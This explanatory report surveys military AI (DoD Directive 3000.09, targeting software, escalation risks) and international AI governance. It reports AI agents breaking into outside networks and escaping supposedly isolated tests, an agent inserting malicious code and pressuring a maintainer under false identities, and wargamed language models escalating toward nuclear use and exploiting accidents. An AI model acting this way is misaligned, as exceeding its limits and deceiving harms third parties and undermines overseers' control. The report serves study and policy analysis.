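The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which revises a 2012 version. It requires realistic tests against an enemy who adapts. The Pentagon tests all its weapons, but most autonomous ones also need approval from senior officials before development and again before use, according to DoD ManTech, a Pentagon technology programme. The text in AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* also requires clear information about what the system is doing and controls that trained operators can readily understand. These rules address some of Patriot's problems, but a clear display does not give a crew more time or make them more sceptical.

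The directive fits Maven poorly because Maven recommends targets to people and does not fire anything itself. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues for treating the whole chain from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system, which it says would require a new definition of an autonomous weapon. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* favours a more modest update. The choice matters because software that only advises a human can escape the extra review even if the human accepts almost everything it proposes.

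On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by September 3 and then review it every year. The order aimed partly to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would protect troops and allies if the new version shortened testing or limited human judgement. Frequent revision could improve the rules, since AI changes faster than they do. But DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) notes that the Pentagon has disclosed little about which weapons go through the directive's weapons review, so outsiders will struggle to judge the results of any revision.

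The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the doctrine envisions a move from systems in which a human starts each action to systems in which AI starts it and a human monitors. After that change, an attack would go ahead even if the human was distracted, because it would no longer need a human to start it. The doctrine's reasoning is partly competitive, since it says that rivals' progress in AI, along with the speed of future wars, may require fully autonomous systems. It also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas, and the Pentagon says that a human is still involved in every critical decision.

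The Pentagon now has fewer people to judge its tests. Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 so that someone independent of the service buying a weapon would assess it. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff from 94 to 46 and end its contractor support, saying that many of its functions were redundant. The services still carry out tests themselves, so the cut does not necessarily mean less testing of AI weapons. But the Army's handling of the Patriot software shows the risk of letting the organisation that wants a weapon judge it.

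The use of such weapons is likely to grow. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that Hegseth proposed the new command in October 2026 and that a memo in early December set deadlines for planning it.

Much less is known about Chinese practice. China has published no counterpart to Directive 3000.09, although its government said in a 2021 position paper that humans should keep control of weapons. In 2024, Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reviewed dozens of Chinese journal articles on military AI and found that Chinese defence experts worried about poor data, inadequate testing and systems that commanders could not trust. His review is good evidence that these experts recognise the problem, but it does not show what tests a Chinese weapon has to pass or whether a commander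 under pressure can skip them.

### More precise strikes or faster mistakes?

Supporters of military AI say it makes strikes more precise, while critics say it multiplies errors by speeding up targeting. Both can be right. If staff choose 100 targets a day and get 2% wrong, they make two mistaken strikes a day. If AI halves the error rate but raises the number of targets to 1,000, they make ten a day.

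"Precise" can mean that a missile hits its coordinates or that the coordinates were well chosen. A missile can land exactly where its operators aimed it and still destroy a school. Matviyuk, who has no inside knowledge of the Minab strike, thinks this happened there. Guided missiles already hit their coordinates accurately, so the question is whether AI helps operators choose better ones.

People make deadly targeting errors without AI. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, and in 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians after the military misidentified its target. Software could prevent some of these errors by comparing new satellite images with old ones or searching the internet for a school at the target's address. Palantir's new checks have reportedly caught anomalies, which is early evidence that such software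 can help, but nobody can say how much safer the checks make a strike without a count of the errors they catch and miss.

The evidence that AI increases the pace is stronger. US forces had hit 13,000 targets in Iran by April 6. Steven Feldstein, a former US official quoted by O'Connor, warned that operators have very little time to review each target and that a single design flaw can cause outsized harm when so much depends on the software. Minab shows how haste can let an old error through, but one case is not enough to estimate how many of the other strikes were mistaken.

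Faster strikes might still save lives if they shortened the war. By July, Cooper had reportedly told the Pentagon that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, yet Iran was still fighting in late November. The length of a war depends on much more than targeting, but this war gives the argument little support.

Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that checking the results afterwards matters more than whether a human or a machine decides. A military could find out whether its AI tools help by comparing the number of mistakes in strikes made with and without them. Lewis added that armed forces don't get features that prevent civilian harm because they rarely ask for them.

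## Could an AI accident start or widen a war between great powers?

An accident is unlikely to cause a war unless a government believes the other side acted on purpose, or acts on a false report before anyone corrects it. AI could lead to this in three ways. An autonomous weapon could fire on a rival's forces, an AI system could give leaders a false warning or bad advice, or a civilian AI agent could break into a rival's network and be mistaken for a state attacker. No AI accident has yet started a war between great powers, so the evidence comes from near misses, simulations and older accidents.

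### A weapon that fires on its own

Suppose an uncrewed American patrol boat in the South China Sea mistakes a Chinese ship's sharp turn for the start of an attack and opens fire. The ship's automatic defences fire back. Commanders on both sides soon learn that shots were exchanged, but not that a software error caused the first one, and one of them orders a larger strike. Requiring an operator's approval could have prevented the first shot, but the return fire would have come too quickly for anyone to stop. The larger strike would take minutes or hours to organise, so a call to the other side could still prevent it.

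CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes the common fear that such exchanges could grow into "flash wars". Nobody has the authority to order two opposing navies to pause, the way the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading during the flash crash of 2010.

The research organisation RAND tested the danger in a wargame before the boom in language models, as RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) reports. Human players represented China, the United States and its allies in a future conflict where all sides had many autonomous systems. An article for Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation recounts the main moves:

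1. Japan and the United States held exercises near the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims. They set their ships' missile defences to work fully autonomously. China only watched.
2. On the instructions of its AI, China used a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The Americans could not see the point, and the blockade failed.
3. China turned to submarines and drones to keep Japanese ships in port, and an uncrewed cargo ship sank.
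4. Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines. China shot down their uncrewed aircraft.
5. Japan and the United States sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths.
6. China fired missiles at their fleets, which suffered casualties and withdrew. The American side said it would next have considered attacking China's aircraft carriers.

RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. In this account, however, the fully autonomous missile defences caused no trouble, and Japan and the United States decided to sink the submarine after losing only machines. The AI contributed to the escalation mainly by recommending a blockade that the other side could not interpret.

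RAND expects escalation to be least likely when people make the decisions and machines do the fighting, and most likely when machines decide and people are in the line of fire. In its wargame, Japan and the United States were closer to the first arrangement and China to the second. One game with one set of players can only suggest this pattern. The players also changed how much autonomy their weapons had to show resolve. Raising autonomy as a threat is dangerous because it removes the person who could prevent a mistaken shot.

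### A chatbot and a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a chatbot's mistake. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) relays the story from CNN, which relied on four anonymous sources. Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China* gives the steps:

- An analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo.
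- The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme.
- The analyst used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.
- The military planned an armed boarding, and its aircraft took off.
- Officials discovered the mistake and called off the operation.

The formatting may have done as much harm as the original error. An officer may doubt a chatbot's answer, but a standard report looks as though trained analysts have checked it. The analyst could have compared the answer with the ship's manifest, and anyone who received the report could have asked for the evidence behind it.

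One of CNN's sources said the report "almost started a war". Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, suggests that the incident could even have led to human extinction. An earlier case makes both claims look too strong. In 1993, American intelligence wrongly believed that a Chinese cargo ship, the *Yinhe*, was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The US Navy shadowed the ship for weeks until inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found no such ingredients. China was furious but did not respond with force. An armed boarding would have been more provocative, especially if anyone had died, but war would still have required several more decisions.

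The *Yinhe* incident also shows that intelligence agencies make such mistakes without AI. Chatbots could make them more common, because one analyst can now produce a convincing report in minutes. Biddle's broader and stronger point is that humans supervised the AI throughout this case, whereas people worry about AI escaping human control.

The American and Chinese presidents agreed in 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but those humans can still be misinformed. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that AI in nuclear command systems, and in the systems that supply them with information, could give leaders false confidence in what they are told.

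### The false alarm of 1983

The standard example of a person stopping a machine's error is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty in a bunker near Moscow on September 26, 1983. A new satellite system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Relations were very tense because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner earlier that month, killing 269 people. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, he did not fully trust the new system, and ground radar showed nothing. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as launches.

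The Petrov case shows that a warning system can report an attack with high confidence and be wrong, and that a person may catch the error by using knowledge the system lacks. Whether Petrov prevented a nuclear war is uncertain. He had no authority to launch missiles, and if he had reported an attack, his superiors and then the Soviet leadership would have had to believe it while the radar still showed nothing. Nobody knows what they would have done.

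The Petrov case is also weak evidence that people can be relied on to overrule machines. Petrov was an engineer, and he later said that colleagues with purely military training would have reported an attack. He also had several minutes and a second set of sensors, while the Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 could have overruled their equipment but had little time or other information. American officers also had time and other sensors in 1979, when a training tape put a simulated Soviet attack on their screens and they found no sign of it on satellites or radar.

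Human control of nuclear weapons is a better safeguard when leaders have time and independent sources of information. An AI system that merged satellite and radar data into a single assessment might have rejected the false alarm in 1983, but it could also have hidden the disagreement between the two sources that helped Petrov recognise the error.

### Language models in simulated crises

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) tested five models, all now long out of date, in three scenarios. They ran each combination of model and scenario ten times. In each run, eight copies of one model governed eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from disarmament to nuclear attack. Average escalation was higher at the end than at the start in every combination, although most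 of the increases were not statistically significant.

GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. In the scenario that began peacefully, GPT-3.5 averaged 1.2 nuclear attacks per game, though these made up only 0.2% of its actions. A version of GPT-4 without safety training averaged about 20.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. They played 21 games totaling 329 turns. On every turn, each side announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

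At least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 95% of the games. This may overstate how often the models used nuclear weapons, because Payne counted everything at or above that level, and the scale ranks a threat of strategic attack above tactical use. No model ever made a concession, even when it was losing.

Payne's game also included accidents. A nuclear-level move had a 5–15% chance of turning into a more extreme one, and only the side that made the move knew that the change was unintended. That side could announce that it had been a mistake but could not prove it. Two of the three all-out nuclear attacks were accidents that occurred after GPT-5.2 had chosen something less extreme. Gemini chose the third deliberately. Some models tried to take advantage of their accidents, reasoning that they now looked dangerously unpredictable.

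GPT-5.2 reached the level of nuclear use in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. A government that tested such a model only without deadlines could mistake it for a cautious one.

*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) got a different result. Its models set their own goals and described their moves freely instead of choosing from a list. The two countries avoided war, even after one received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson told that country to settle a border dispute on its own terms, the game turned nuclear. They ran each version only a few times, so they cannot be sure that the new goal caused the change.

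Running more games with the same model would not reveal its biases, because they would affect every game. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic wargames, France invaded Russia in 1812 regardless of what had happened earlier. A model may likewise repeat what its training data says about past nuclear crises instead of responding to the current one.

These games are useful evidence of what advice a model might give and how easily a deadline or a goal could change it, but much weaker evidence of what a government would do. A real leader can consult allies, wait a day or call the enemy, and has a family that could die in the war. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

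*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) more directly compared language models with 107 national security experts, using a fictional crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts. But the experts were also playing a game, and might have behaved differently in a real crisis.

### Proving that an intrusion was an accident

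If the OpenAI agent that broke into an Australian government website in June 2026 had instead entered the network of a Chinese power company, engineers there would have seen an intrusion from American servers. Beijing might have concluded that the United States was preparing to cut off the electricity, and attacked American networks in return. Washington, unaware of the agent, might have treated this as an unprovoked attack and retaliated.

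OpenAI could have stopped this chain of events by noticing and reporting the intrusion. Chinese officials could have asked for an explanation before responding, and American officials could have questioned U.S. companies before denying involvement.

But an explanation helps only if the other side believes it. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* cites Christopher LaRoche, who wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in November 2026 that it was unclear how Beijing or Washington would assure the other that no deliberate attack was underway. LaRoche thought a hotline would be a step in the right direction. A hotline would deliver the explanation quickly, but a spy agency caught spying could also use it to claim an accident.

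Suppose Beijing thinks that one in five such intrusions is accidental. It expects Washington to admit every accident, but also to claim an accident after half of its deliberate attacks. Such a claim then raises Beijing's estimate of the probability of an accident only from 20% to 33%. If Washington also supplies evidence that it could fake after only one in 20 deliberate attacks, the estimate rises to 83%. The evidence therefore has to be something that an attacker would struggle to produce or be reluctant to give up.

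| Possible evidence | Why it helps | Why a rival might doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| A warning before the victim complains | An attacker would normally stay quiet | The attacker may have expected discovery |
| The agent's instructions and full logs | They show the task and each step | The company could have edited them |
| Break-ins by the same agent elsewhere, including at home | A state would choose its targets more carefully | The other break-ins could be cover |
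| Help with repairs and the return of stolen data | An attacker would lose its access | Copies of the data may remain |
| An examination by outside experts | Somebody else confirms the records | Both sides must trust the experts |

An early warning from the developer would be among the most convincing evidence that an incident was an accident, but developers have often been unable to give one. Some of the break-ins by Anthropic's agents happened as early as April 2026, but the company found them only in late July, when it reviewed 141,006 security tests after OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face. Gallagher, Manson and Robertson report in *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security* that the tests were supposed to be cut off from the internet. If one of the victims had been Chinese and Beijing had asked about it in May, American officials could have denied involvement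 in good faith, and the discovery in July would have made them look like liars.

The agent's behaviour may not show whether an incident was an accident or an attack either. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* describes tests in July by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which agents took unauthorised actions against real people or projects in 10 of 122 runs. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer, as a foreign spy might have done. The testers had switched off some safeguards and found no resulting harm.

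In October, US agencies defined a "control incident" as a significant action in which a highly capable AI agent breaches its limits without direction from an operator or an adversary. A foreign victim would struggle to apply this definition because it depends on instructions that only the operator can see.

The model's country of origin is also a poor clue to who is behind an attack, because anyone can run an open-weight model. Gallagher and colleagues report that Hugging Face used a Chinese one to investigate OpenAI's break-in. An attack that uses a Chinese model could therefore come from an American company or a criminal in a third country.

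The risk depends heavily on how much the two governments already trust each other. Australia is an American ally, and it treated the break-in as a company's failure. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing told Channel 4 News' *Comparing 2026 AI race to 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis* that such an incident would be more dangerous between countries with less trust, because people would not know whether a model had malfunctioned or someone had acted deliberately.

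Still, governments tolerate a great deal of hacking. In 2020, the United States discovered that Russian spies had entered several of its government departments through software made by SolarWinds. It responded by imposing sanctions and expelling ten diplomats. An accidental break-in at a website would probably have milder consequences. The danger would be much greater if an agent cut off electricity, or entered a military network during a crisis over Taiwan.

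### Reasons to expect restraint

Machines can also calm a crisis by showing leaders what has happened. In November 2022 a missile killed two people in Poland, a member of NATO, and early reports blamed Russia. Within hours, President Biden said that, given its trajectory, the missile was unlikely to have been launched from Russia. NATO said the next day that it was probably a stray Ukrainian air-defence missile. The alliance did not need AI for this, but software that compared tracking data faster could help leaders learn sooner where a missile came from. This would help only if the software was right, and the chatbot that misidentified the Chinese ship's cargo made its mistake while combining several sources in a similar way.

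Losing a machine may provoke a government less than losing a crew. In June 2019, Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. President Trump called off a retaliatory strike at the last moment, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of a drone. An Iranian commander said that his forces had chosen not to shoot down a crewed American plane nearby. But if shooting down a drone is less likely to bring retaliation, drones are also more tempting to attack. RAND suggests that crewed systems may deter an enemy better, and in its wargame the destruction of uncrewed aircraft helped lead to the first deaths.

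Nuclear-armed rivals have also had serious accidents without going to war. In March 2022, India accidentally fired a cruise missile that flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistan. India took two days to explain publicly what had happened. Pakistan protested and demanded a joint investigation, but did not retaliate. It helped that the missile carried no warhead and killed nobody, and that the two countries were not in a crisis.

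A record of serious incidents that did not lead to war offers limited reassurance. If each of 50 incidents had carried a 2% risk of war, rival powers would still have had a 36% chance of getting through all of them without one. If AI then caused 50 more incidents with the same risk, the chance that at least one of those would lead to war would be 64%.

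## Which international rules cover civilian AI, and where do they stop?

An AI agent that accidentally cuts power to a foreign city is less likely to cause a crisis if its developer has to tell the affected government at once. Of the main international rules on civilian AI, only the European Union's AI Act requires developers to report such accidents, and the reports go to European authorities. Most of the others commit governments to little more than discussing AI, studying it or sharing ways to test it.

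### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a forum for governments. The panel's 40 members have a mandate to inform policy without prescribing it. They serve as individuals, not as representatives of their countries. Two are from the United States, two from China and one from Russia.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) reported in its preliminary findings of July 2026 that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow their instructions, and growing evidence that some already don't. It also found that most countries lack the expertise to assess the most capable models, and that the institutions needed for independent assessment "remain embryonic". Because the panel includes experts from both leading powers, neither government can easily dismiss its findings as the other's propaganda.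 But the panel reviews existing evidence and cannot demand a company's logs, so it could not have checked OpenAI's account of the Medicare breach.

The forum, called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, met in Geneva on July 6 and 7. Every UN member could take part, although the United States played only a low-level role, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). The co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, produced an 18-page summary of the meeting. The summary is not binding because it records a discussion, not an agreement.

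The Dialogue will hold its second session in New York in May 2027, and the General Assembly has not yet authorised any sessions after that. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) expects the next co-chairs to work towards common understandings on priority areas. It warns that including every country gives the Dialogue its legitimacy but makes it hard to agree on more than the minimum that all of them will accept.

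### Four summits

Britain began a separate series of AI summits in 2023 at Bletchley Park, where the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI. At the Seoul summit in 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its severe risks below limits they set themselves. The United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration at the 2025 Paris summit.

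The United States rejoined the signatories at New Delhi in February 2026, when 86 countries, again including China, endorsed a declaration calling for secure and trustworthy AI. It contained no concrete commitments, as Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reports, though it highlighted some voluntary initiatives. The number of countries had tripled since Bletchley, partly because the declaration required so little of them.

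The Seoul promises were more specific, but nobody can enforce them. Anthropic was one of the 16 companies that made them. In the month of the New Delhi summit, it dropped its own pledge to stop training models if its safeguards couldn't keep up with them, and it faced no consequence except criticism.

### The network of government testers

Several governments agreed in Seoul to link their AI safety institutes. Since December 2025 the group has been called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK's AI Security Institute coordinates it. The other members include the United States, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Kenya and the EU, but not China.

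The network has no power over companies or governments. Its members compare methods and run joint exercises, such as one in July 2025 on whether agents leak sensitive information or pose cybersecurity risks. Comparing methods matters because small differences can change a result. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of breaking into a test system each time it tries. An institute that gives it one attempt will probably see it fail, while one that gives it ten has a 65% chance of seeing it succeed at least once. Without a common method, the two institutes' governments might disagree about whether the agent is safe.

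The institutes also depend on companies for access to unreleased models. Brookings reports that the American institute, CAISI, has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. In a June 2026 order, the president asked developers to voluntarily give the US government up to 30 days' access to models before release. The order rules out mandatory licensing. In October the government renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

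### A treaty that is not yet in force

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Parties to the treaty would have to assess the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and provide remedies for people whose rights AI violates. They would also exchange information, "as appropriate", about AI's significant effects on these values, but that wording is too vague to guarantee a prompt warning of an accident.

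The treaty needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. By October 2026 it had 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan, but only the EU had ratified it, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The EU is not a member of the Council, so at least three of the four remaining ratifications must come from members. Neither China nor Russia has signed.

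Even if it enters into force, the treaty would let each country decide how to deal with companies. Norway has said it will apply the treaty's principles directly to private actors, while Ukraine chose to take "other appropriate measures". A country could therefore comply while placing much weaker duties on its developers than its neighbours do. The treaty also largely exempts national security and research on systems that are not yet in use.

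### The EU's incident rules

The AI Act applies to companies that offer AI in the EU, wherever they are based. It contains two duties to report accidents, on different timetables.

Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must already report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations belongs in this category. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. Since August 2026, the AI Office has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover for breaking the rules.

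A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed and Meta has rejected, sets deadlines for a first report. They run from the day the developer learns of its model's involvement:

- Two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- Five days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- Ten days for a death
- Fifteen days for other serious harm to health, property or the environment

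OpenAI emailed Services Australia 29 days after its security team recorded the Medicare breach. If the agent had entered a French government website, the five-day limit might have forced a much earlier report. But the agent was experimental, and the Act generally excludes research and testing before release. OpenAI could also have argued that the breach was not serious.

The other duty covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that help run a power grid or decide who gets a job. Their providers must report serious incidents to the authorities of the EU country where they happened, within 15 days in most cases. This duty was due to take effect in August 2026, but according to Brookings, the EU has postponed the high-risk rules until December 2027 for most of these systems. The delay fits the European retreat from safety that Wilkinson and colleagues described, but it also gives companies time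 to learn what compliance involves, since the technical standards are late. A European committee approved the first of them only this year.

Neither duty requires anyone to warn a government outside the EU. If an American AI agent damaged hospitals in both Spain and Morocco, the developer might have to report only the Spanish case. Other authorities are drawing up their own definitions of an incident. Participants in a Brookings meeting in July warned that different methods could make reports hard to compare, although California and New York have coordinated theirs.

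### China's new organisation

China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. A year later, 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Eight more, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed at the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The Business Times' *Waico* (2026) reports that no G7 or EU country was among the original signatories.

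By November, WAICO had 38 founding members, and China had become the first to ratify the agreement, according to Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026). Russia accepted it later that month. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026) says the agreement takes effect on November 26, but that may be only the date of Russia's own decree, so it is unclear whether the agreement is in force. The members have already held their first summit in Beijing, where Iran raised the strike on the school in Minab, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*.

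WAICO's main functions include harmonising technical standards, making AI systems work together and supporting open-source software, according to RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026). None of these functions requires anyone to report or investigate an accident. Speakers at the Brookings meeting said WAICO was more about optics than clear commitments. That may underrate its work on standards. If dozens of countries adopt Chinese models along with common technical rules, those rules will affect how reliable the systems are, even if they are not binding.

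### What general international law adds

States also have duties under customary international law, which applies without a treaty. One is to take reasonable care that activities on their territory do not seriously harm other states. In the classic case, fumes from a privately owned smelter in British Columbia damaged land in Washington State. A tribunal held Canada responsible in 1941 and ordered controls on the smelter.

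The duty can include giving a warning. In 1946, two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, and 44 sailors died. The International Court of Justice found that Albania must have known about the mines and should have warned the ships. In 2010, the court added that states must assess the environmental impact of industrial projects that could significantly harm a neighbour.

By analogy, the United States would not automatically be responsible for what an American company's model did abroad. A company's acts count as the state's own only in special cases, such as when the government directed them. But the United States could be responsible for its own failure to take reasonable precautions if it knew, or should have known, that the model posed a serious danger.

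A victim would struggle to win such a case for several reasons:

- **Seriousness.** The law does not cover minor harm, which would probably rule out a claim over the Medicare breach.
- **Knowledge.** The company may know about a fault months before its government does, and the evidence is in the company's logs.
- **Reasonable care.** Courts would probably compare a government's conduct with that of others. If no government requires a certain test, a victim will find it hard to prove that one of them should have.
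- **Location.** A Chinese open-weight model could run on a Malaysian server and damage a German factory. Malaysia might not know that the model was there, and China could no longer control it.
- **Scope.** Most precedents concern physical harm. Britain said in 2021 that there was not yet enough state practice to establish a specific duty of this kind in cyberspace.
- **Courts.** The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states consent. The United States withdrew its general consent in the 1980s, and China and Russia have not given theirs.

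Even a state that wins its case may gain little. Albania did not settle with Britain until the 1990s. After Chernobyl, no government brought a claim against the Soviet Union. Such outcomes weaken the law as a deterrent. In the earlier hypothetical, a test costs $10 million and averts $4 million of harm at home and $16 million abroad. A government that cared only about its own costs would require the test if it expected to pay for more than 37.5% of the foreign harm, but it has little reason to expect that given these precedents.

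### Where the gaps are

The table compares these instruments on the six functions needed to contain an accident. A dash means the instrument does not perform the function to any useful extent.

| Instrument | Shared standards | Testing before use | Notification | Independent investigation | Compensation | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel and Dialogue | Evidence and discussion | – | – | – | – | – |
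| Summits | Voluntary principles | Company promises | – | – | – | – |
| Institute network | Common methods | Joint exercises | – | – | – | – |
| Council of Europe treaty (not in force) | Broad principles | Risk assessment | Vague exchange of information | – | Remedies for rights violations | Reports to other members |
| EU AI Act | Binding in the EU | For some models and systems | To EU authorities | AI Office can examine models | – | Fines |
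| WAICO | Planned | – | – | – | – | – |
| Customary law | Reasonable care | Environmental impact assessments | Warning of known dangers | – | If the victim proves its case | Only with consent |

The standards column is full because governments can endorse principles without giving up much. The investigation column is the emptiest because an investigation would require a company to open its logs and model to outsiders. Companies regard these as trade secrets, and the United States and China increasingly treat them as matters of national security. The EU's AI Office can demand documents and evaluate a model to enforce the AI Act, but it has no mandate to investigate the causes of an accident in Kenya or Brazil.

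The AI Act does not cover compensation because the EU deals with it elsewhere. The European Commission withdrew a proposed law on AI liability in 2025, but a revised directive on defective products, including software, is due to apply from December 9, 2026. The directive lets individuals claim for injury, damaged property or lost data, but a foreign government or a hospital that had to close could not use it.

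The dashes for enforcement reflect the lack of any authority above states. No existing instrument places a specific, enforceable duty concerning AI accidents on both the United States and China. The United States signed the Council of Europe treaty but has not ratified it, and China belongs to WAICO, which the United States has not joined. The AI Act binds American and Chinese companies that sell in Europe, but not their governments.

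The protection a country gets therefore depends largely on where it is. Suppose an American company's agent causes a blackout in Lyon while helping to run the grid. If the agent uses a model covered by the code, the company should send the AI Office a first report within two days, and the office could fine it for failing to report. If the blackout happens in Nairobi instead, Kenya's seat at the Global Dialogue and its membership of the institute network give it no right to a report. Kenya would have to rely on its own law, the developer's goodwill or a lawsuit.

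These instruments leave out military AI almost entirely, and the AI Act excludes it expressly.

### Why governments want different rules

The Trump administration opposes global regulation of AI. In September 2025, White House adviser Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. In February 2026, the United States and Paraguay cast the only votes against appointing the UN panel. American officials argue that slow, bureaucratic rules would hold back innovation. A global limit would also hurt the United States the most, because its companies are ahead.

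Washington does want partners. Its Pax Silica initiative, which aims to secure supplies of chips and minerals, had 24 signatories by June 2026. That month the United States and 34 other countries also signed a statement favouring AI growth. Brookings notes that many Pax Silica members want assurance that they will keep their access to American models. This gives Washington leverage to spread safety standards, but it has mostly used that leverage for supply chains and trade.

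China says the UN should be at the centre of AI governance and presents WAICO as consistent with that aim. Every country has one vote in the UN General Assembly, and many developing countries share China's objections to American technology restrictions. President Xi Jinping warned in July against stretching the idea of national security too far in AI, The Business Times reports. A UN-centred system also suits Beijing because, although the UN can host discussions and publish reports, no one could inspect a Chinese laboratory without China's consent.

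Many developing countries care most about getting access to AI and learning to use it. In more than 1,500 written submissions to the Global Dialogue, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026). That priority makes sense for a government with few computers and no frontier developer to regulate. Some countries seek help from both sides. Kazakhstan, for example, joined Pax Silica in June and signed the WAICO agreement in July.

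Capacity and safety overlap more than the ranking suggests. A country that trains its own testers can check whether a foreign model works in its languages and hospitals, and read an incident report critically. If it spent money only on data centres and subscriptions, it would use more AI without getting better at judging it.

Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, said that agreement among 193 states was "almost impossible" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*). In practice, governments can agree on broad texts, as they did in New Delhi, but they rarely accept duties that would burden their own companies.

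### Does the UN process entrench concentration?

The UN panel reports that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China 15%. It warns that this concentration could undermine democratic accountability. *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It* (McNeil, 2026) argues that the UN's remedy makes the problem worse. The UN wants AI to spread quickly to poorer countries, which requires investment and expertise from the companies that already dominate the industry. A country could build its own data centre and still depend on Nvidia's chips, Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud services and OpenAI's models. A proposed UN fund for AI could have the same effect if those companies supplied much of its money or computing power.

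The membership of another UN body, the AI for Good Global Commission, gives critics some support. Launched in July to expand access to AI, the commission includes heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and China's ZTE. Stokel-Walker reports that it has no members from civil society or universities, and that their absence prompted an open letter of protest. The commission has no regulatory power, but it can influence which projects governments and companies support.

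McNeil is mainly concerned with power, but dependence also makes correlated failures more likely. The affected countries would then rely on the same foreign company to find the fault and tell them about it.

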